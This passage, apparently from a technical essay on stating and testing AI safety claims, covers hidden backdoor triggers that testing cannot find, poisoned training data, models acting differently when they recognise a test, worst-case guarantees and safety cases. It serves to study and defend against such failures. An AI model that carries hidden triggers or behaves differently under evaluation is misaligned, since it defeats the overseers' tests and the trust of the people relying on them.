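Adaptive search may also do no better than guessing. Srivastava considers triggers scattered over the inputs in a way that looks random, so the model's earlier answers don't help the evaluator find them. Each query then hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however the evaluator chooses it, and $m$ queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding a trigger. Ordinary users would rarely hit such triggers either, so the danger comes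 from people who know where they are.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can plant triggers in a classifier that no efficient test of its answers will find. For some simple networks, inspecting the weights doesn't help either, under separate assumptions about lattice problems and planted cliques. The existence of secure signatures is unproved, but the 2026 refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't rule it out, because the new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT is still slower than polynomial time (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). An attack on one signature scheme, such as the one on HAWK in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), doesn't refute the assumption either, because the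 theorem requires only one secure scheme.

These theorems cover triggers planted by someone who controls the training process or edits the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that triggers planted through poisoned training data do not have the same protection from detection. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that enough testing will find every hidden trigger, but they don't show that testing can never find one.

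### The counterfactual in the claim

A claim about a cause or an explanation already determines part of the perturbation distribution needed to test it. Testing "the phrase causes the leak" means comparing messages that contain the phrase with otherwise similar messages that don't. Testing "the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income" means varying income over a range that the applicant might plausibly have earned, whereas blanking out the income field tests a different claim.

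This rule works well for rare and specific contexts, because the tester can insert the context instead of waiting for it. A leak that occurs once in 210,000 messages then occurs in almost half of the tests. But somebody must first suspect the phrase that triggers the leak, and the tester still needs to know how common the phrase is to estimate how often the leak will happen in use.

The claim must also specify what stays fixed. If higher income usually comes with a different job, a tester who raises income must decide whether to change the job too. Feature-removal tests involve the same choice, between drawing replacement values independently of the remaining features and drawing them conditionally on those features. Because of the no-free-lunch result for explanations, a tester can't assume that an explanation fitted to one kind of change also holds for the other.

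If an edit makes a conversation look more artificial, evaluation awareness can distort the comparison with the original. For example, a handwritten trigger phrase might reduce leaks only because the model is more likely to classify the conversation as a test. Researchers can check for this by inserting an equally odd but irrelevant phrase and seeing whether behaviour changes in the same way. Attackers are less of a problem for a causal claim about a particular phrase, but its effect is little evidence about the phrases they might discover later.

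### Assuming least and damaging least

Under the principle of maximum entropy, the tester chooses the most spread-out distribution consistent with what they know. The principle is attractive because it seems to remove the tester's preferences from the choice. In causal scrubbing, it uniquely determines the swaps once the tester has fixed the dataset and the hypothesis. For inputs, however, the resulting distribution depends on how the tester describes the possibilities.

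Take the ten-word filter again, and suppose the tester knows nothing about which words will change:

| What the tester spreads probability over evenly | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every subset of the ten positions | 25% |
| The number of changed words, from 0 to 10, then their positions | 33.3% |
| Every ten-word text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 99.98% |

Each of these distributions has maximum entropy under its own description. Adding a fact narrows the range of failure rates. If the tester knows that one word changes on average, the first and third descriptions both have each word change independently with probability 0.1, which gives a failure rate of 1%. The second gives about 2.2%. Maximum entropy is therefore a reasonable way to fill in details once the important facts are specified, but the failure rate depends mostly on those facts.

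Maximising entropy is badly suited to finding safety failures that need a specific context. It spreads probability so widely that any particular phrase gets very little, so a leak that depends on one phrase barely affects the result. Random text may also look unlike anything a user would write, which makes a test easy to recognise. Attackers, by contrast, concentrate on whatever has worked before.

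Optimal ablation uses the replacement that does the least damage, to measure how well a network could do without a part's information. If even this replacement ruins the model's performance, that is strong evidence that the model needs the information. But when the claim is that a circuit is enough, or that a system is safe, using the least damaging replacement makes the test as easy as possible to pass.

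The most damaging replacement is a strict test of a claim that nothing will go wrong, but a lenient test of a claim that a part is important, since almost any part can look important if the replacement is bad enough. A tester who uses either the most or the least damaging replacement should pick the one that makes the claim harder to support. For claims about rare failures, hidden contexts and attackers, this rules out the least damaging replacement.

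### Worst cases and several distributions

A worst-case guarantee handles rare inputs and adaptive attackers better than any average-case guarantee can. It covers every input in a specified set, including one that wouldn't turn up in a billion random draws, and an attacker who stays inside the set gains nothing by learning from earlier attempts. If the set includes both test-like and realistic conversations, the guarantee holds even if the model can tell them apart.

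These advantages hold only for inputs inside the set. In the leak example, a proof that covers every message without the phrase would be correct but useless against somebody who knows the phrase. For language models, certified sets have so far either been small, such as substitutions of about two tokens, or covered every prompt with a guarantee that bounds only one forbidden answer at a time. Tramèr and colleagues showed for images that a distance that matches human judgement is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, so no simple distance will define the set's boundary perfectly.

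A worst case can also be too severe to guide a decision. If every assistant leaks something under some absurd prompt, they all get the same worst-case score, and a developer can't use that score to choose between them. Limiting the set of prompts to those a realistic attacker could find would help, but the limit depends on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and budget.

Reporting results for several distributions shows how the failure rate depends on these choices. It also supports a modest guarantee, since a failure rate that stays below a bound on each distribution stays below it on every mixture of them. With a fixed number of draws from each distribution, the bound that holds for all of them at once loosens as more are tested. If 3,000 draws from each of 20 distributions produce no failures, the bound for all 20 at once with 95% confidence is about 0.2%, twice the bound for a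 single distribution.

That guarantee covers only the mixtures, so 20 distributions without the trigger phrase are no better than one. The tester also chooses the distributions, and fixing the list before seeing any results makes it harder to leave out one that gives unfavorable results. The list is most informative when the distributions differ in a way that matters to the claim, such as how much they look like tests. If the failure rate rises as the conversations become more realistic, the lower rates on the obvious tests are probably a poor guide to real use.

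A developer choosing among these rules should start from the decision the result will inform. To estimate daily harm, the distribution should match the perturbations seen in real use. For a decision to release a system that people will attack, it should be based on a stated attacker, or replaced by a worst case if a proof is available. For a causal explanation, it should match the counterfactual the explanation asserts. Maximum entropy and least damage are better for settling details within one of these choices, and reporting results for several distributions shows how much the remaining details matter.

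### Operating conditions in engineering and safety cases

Engineers in other fields already attach conditions to safety claims. ISO 34501, a standard for automated driving, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions under which it is designed to function. The definition, as quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and features of the traffic or road. For example, a shuttle's domain might be one city district in daylight and without snow.

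An operational design domain is a set of conditions, so it doesn't determine a failure rate by itself. A domain that permits rain is the same for a city where it rains on 5% of days as for one where it rains on 50%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, and proposes a probabilistic model of the domain for testing. With probabilities, a tester can calculate an average failure rate as well as check that the tests include the important conditions.

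*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the boundary from recorded operation instead of relying only on experts. This can capture combinations of conditions that an expert's list would miss, and developers can update the boundary as new data arrive. But the records come from past use, so they offer little information about conditions that haven't yet occurred.

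General-purpose models have no obvious equivalent of roads and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains to them, with the area of application as one category. For an assistant, the conditions might also include its users, languages, tools, permissions and standing instructions. Most of these are easy to write down, and software can enforce some, for example by blocking the assistant's access to payment systems. The content of the messages is much harder to limit.

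Safety cases also require conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) limits the conclusion to "a given application in a given operating environment". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include constraint-based claims, which hold within stated operating limits, among the main types of claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They also warn that teams may mean quite different things by "robustness claim".

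The conditions have to cover the model as well as its inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on language models run by other companies, which may update them without notice. An application's owner might then be relying on evidence about a model no longer in use.

Chaudhary and colleagues give a template for a claim about a language model, in which the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99 on a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. That form is a good start, but the number means little until the reader knows which distribution. Consider the claim "The assistant does not leak private email addresses." A version with its conditions stated could read:

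> With 95% confidence, version 4 of the assistant has less than a 0.1% chance of including an address from the protected list in its reply to one randomly chosen message from a randomly chosen customer. This applies to English-language messages, with the current standing instructions and a temperature of 1.0. The test used one September 2026 message from each of 3,000 customers and sampled one reply to each, and no reply contained a protected address. If the distribution of messages shifts but no event becomes more than 20 times as likely, the bound is 2%. Neither bound covers deliberate attacks. In a separate test, five experienced testers without access to the weights tried up to 50 times to extract each of 200 protected addresses and obtained three of them.

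The rewritten claim is less reassuring, but a reviewer can check it because it specifies the base distribution, the source of randomness in the replies and the measure of failure. Taking one message per customer avoids treating a long conversation as many independent draws. It also gives each customer equal weight, whereas leaks per message depend more on customers who write often. The 20-fold allowance covers that difference if no customer sends more than 20 times the average number of messages, but using it this way leaves less room for changes over time.

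The hardest condition to check is that no event becomes more than 20 times as likely. The company can count messages by topic, language and length, but a harmful phrase may not belong to any category the company tracks. If somebody posted the four-word phrase from the earlier example online, its frequency could rise from one message in 100,000 to one in 100, a 1,000-fold increase, while every total on the company's dashboard stayed almost the same.
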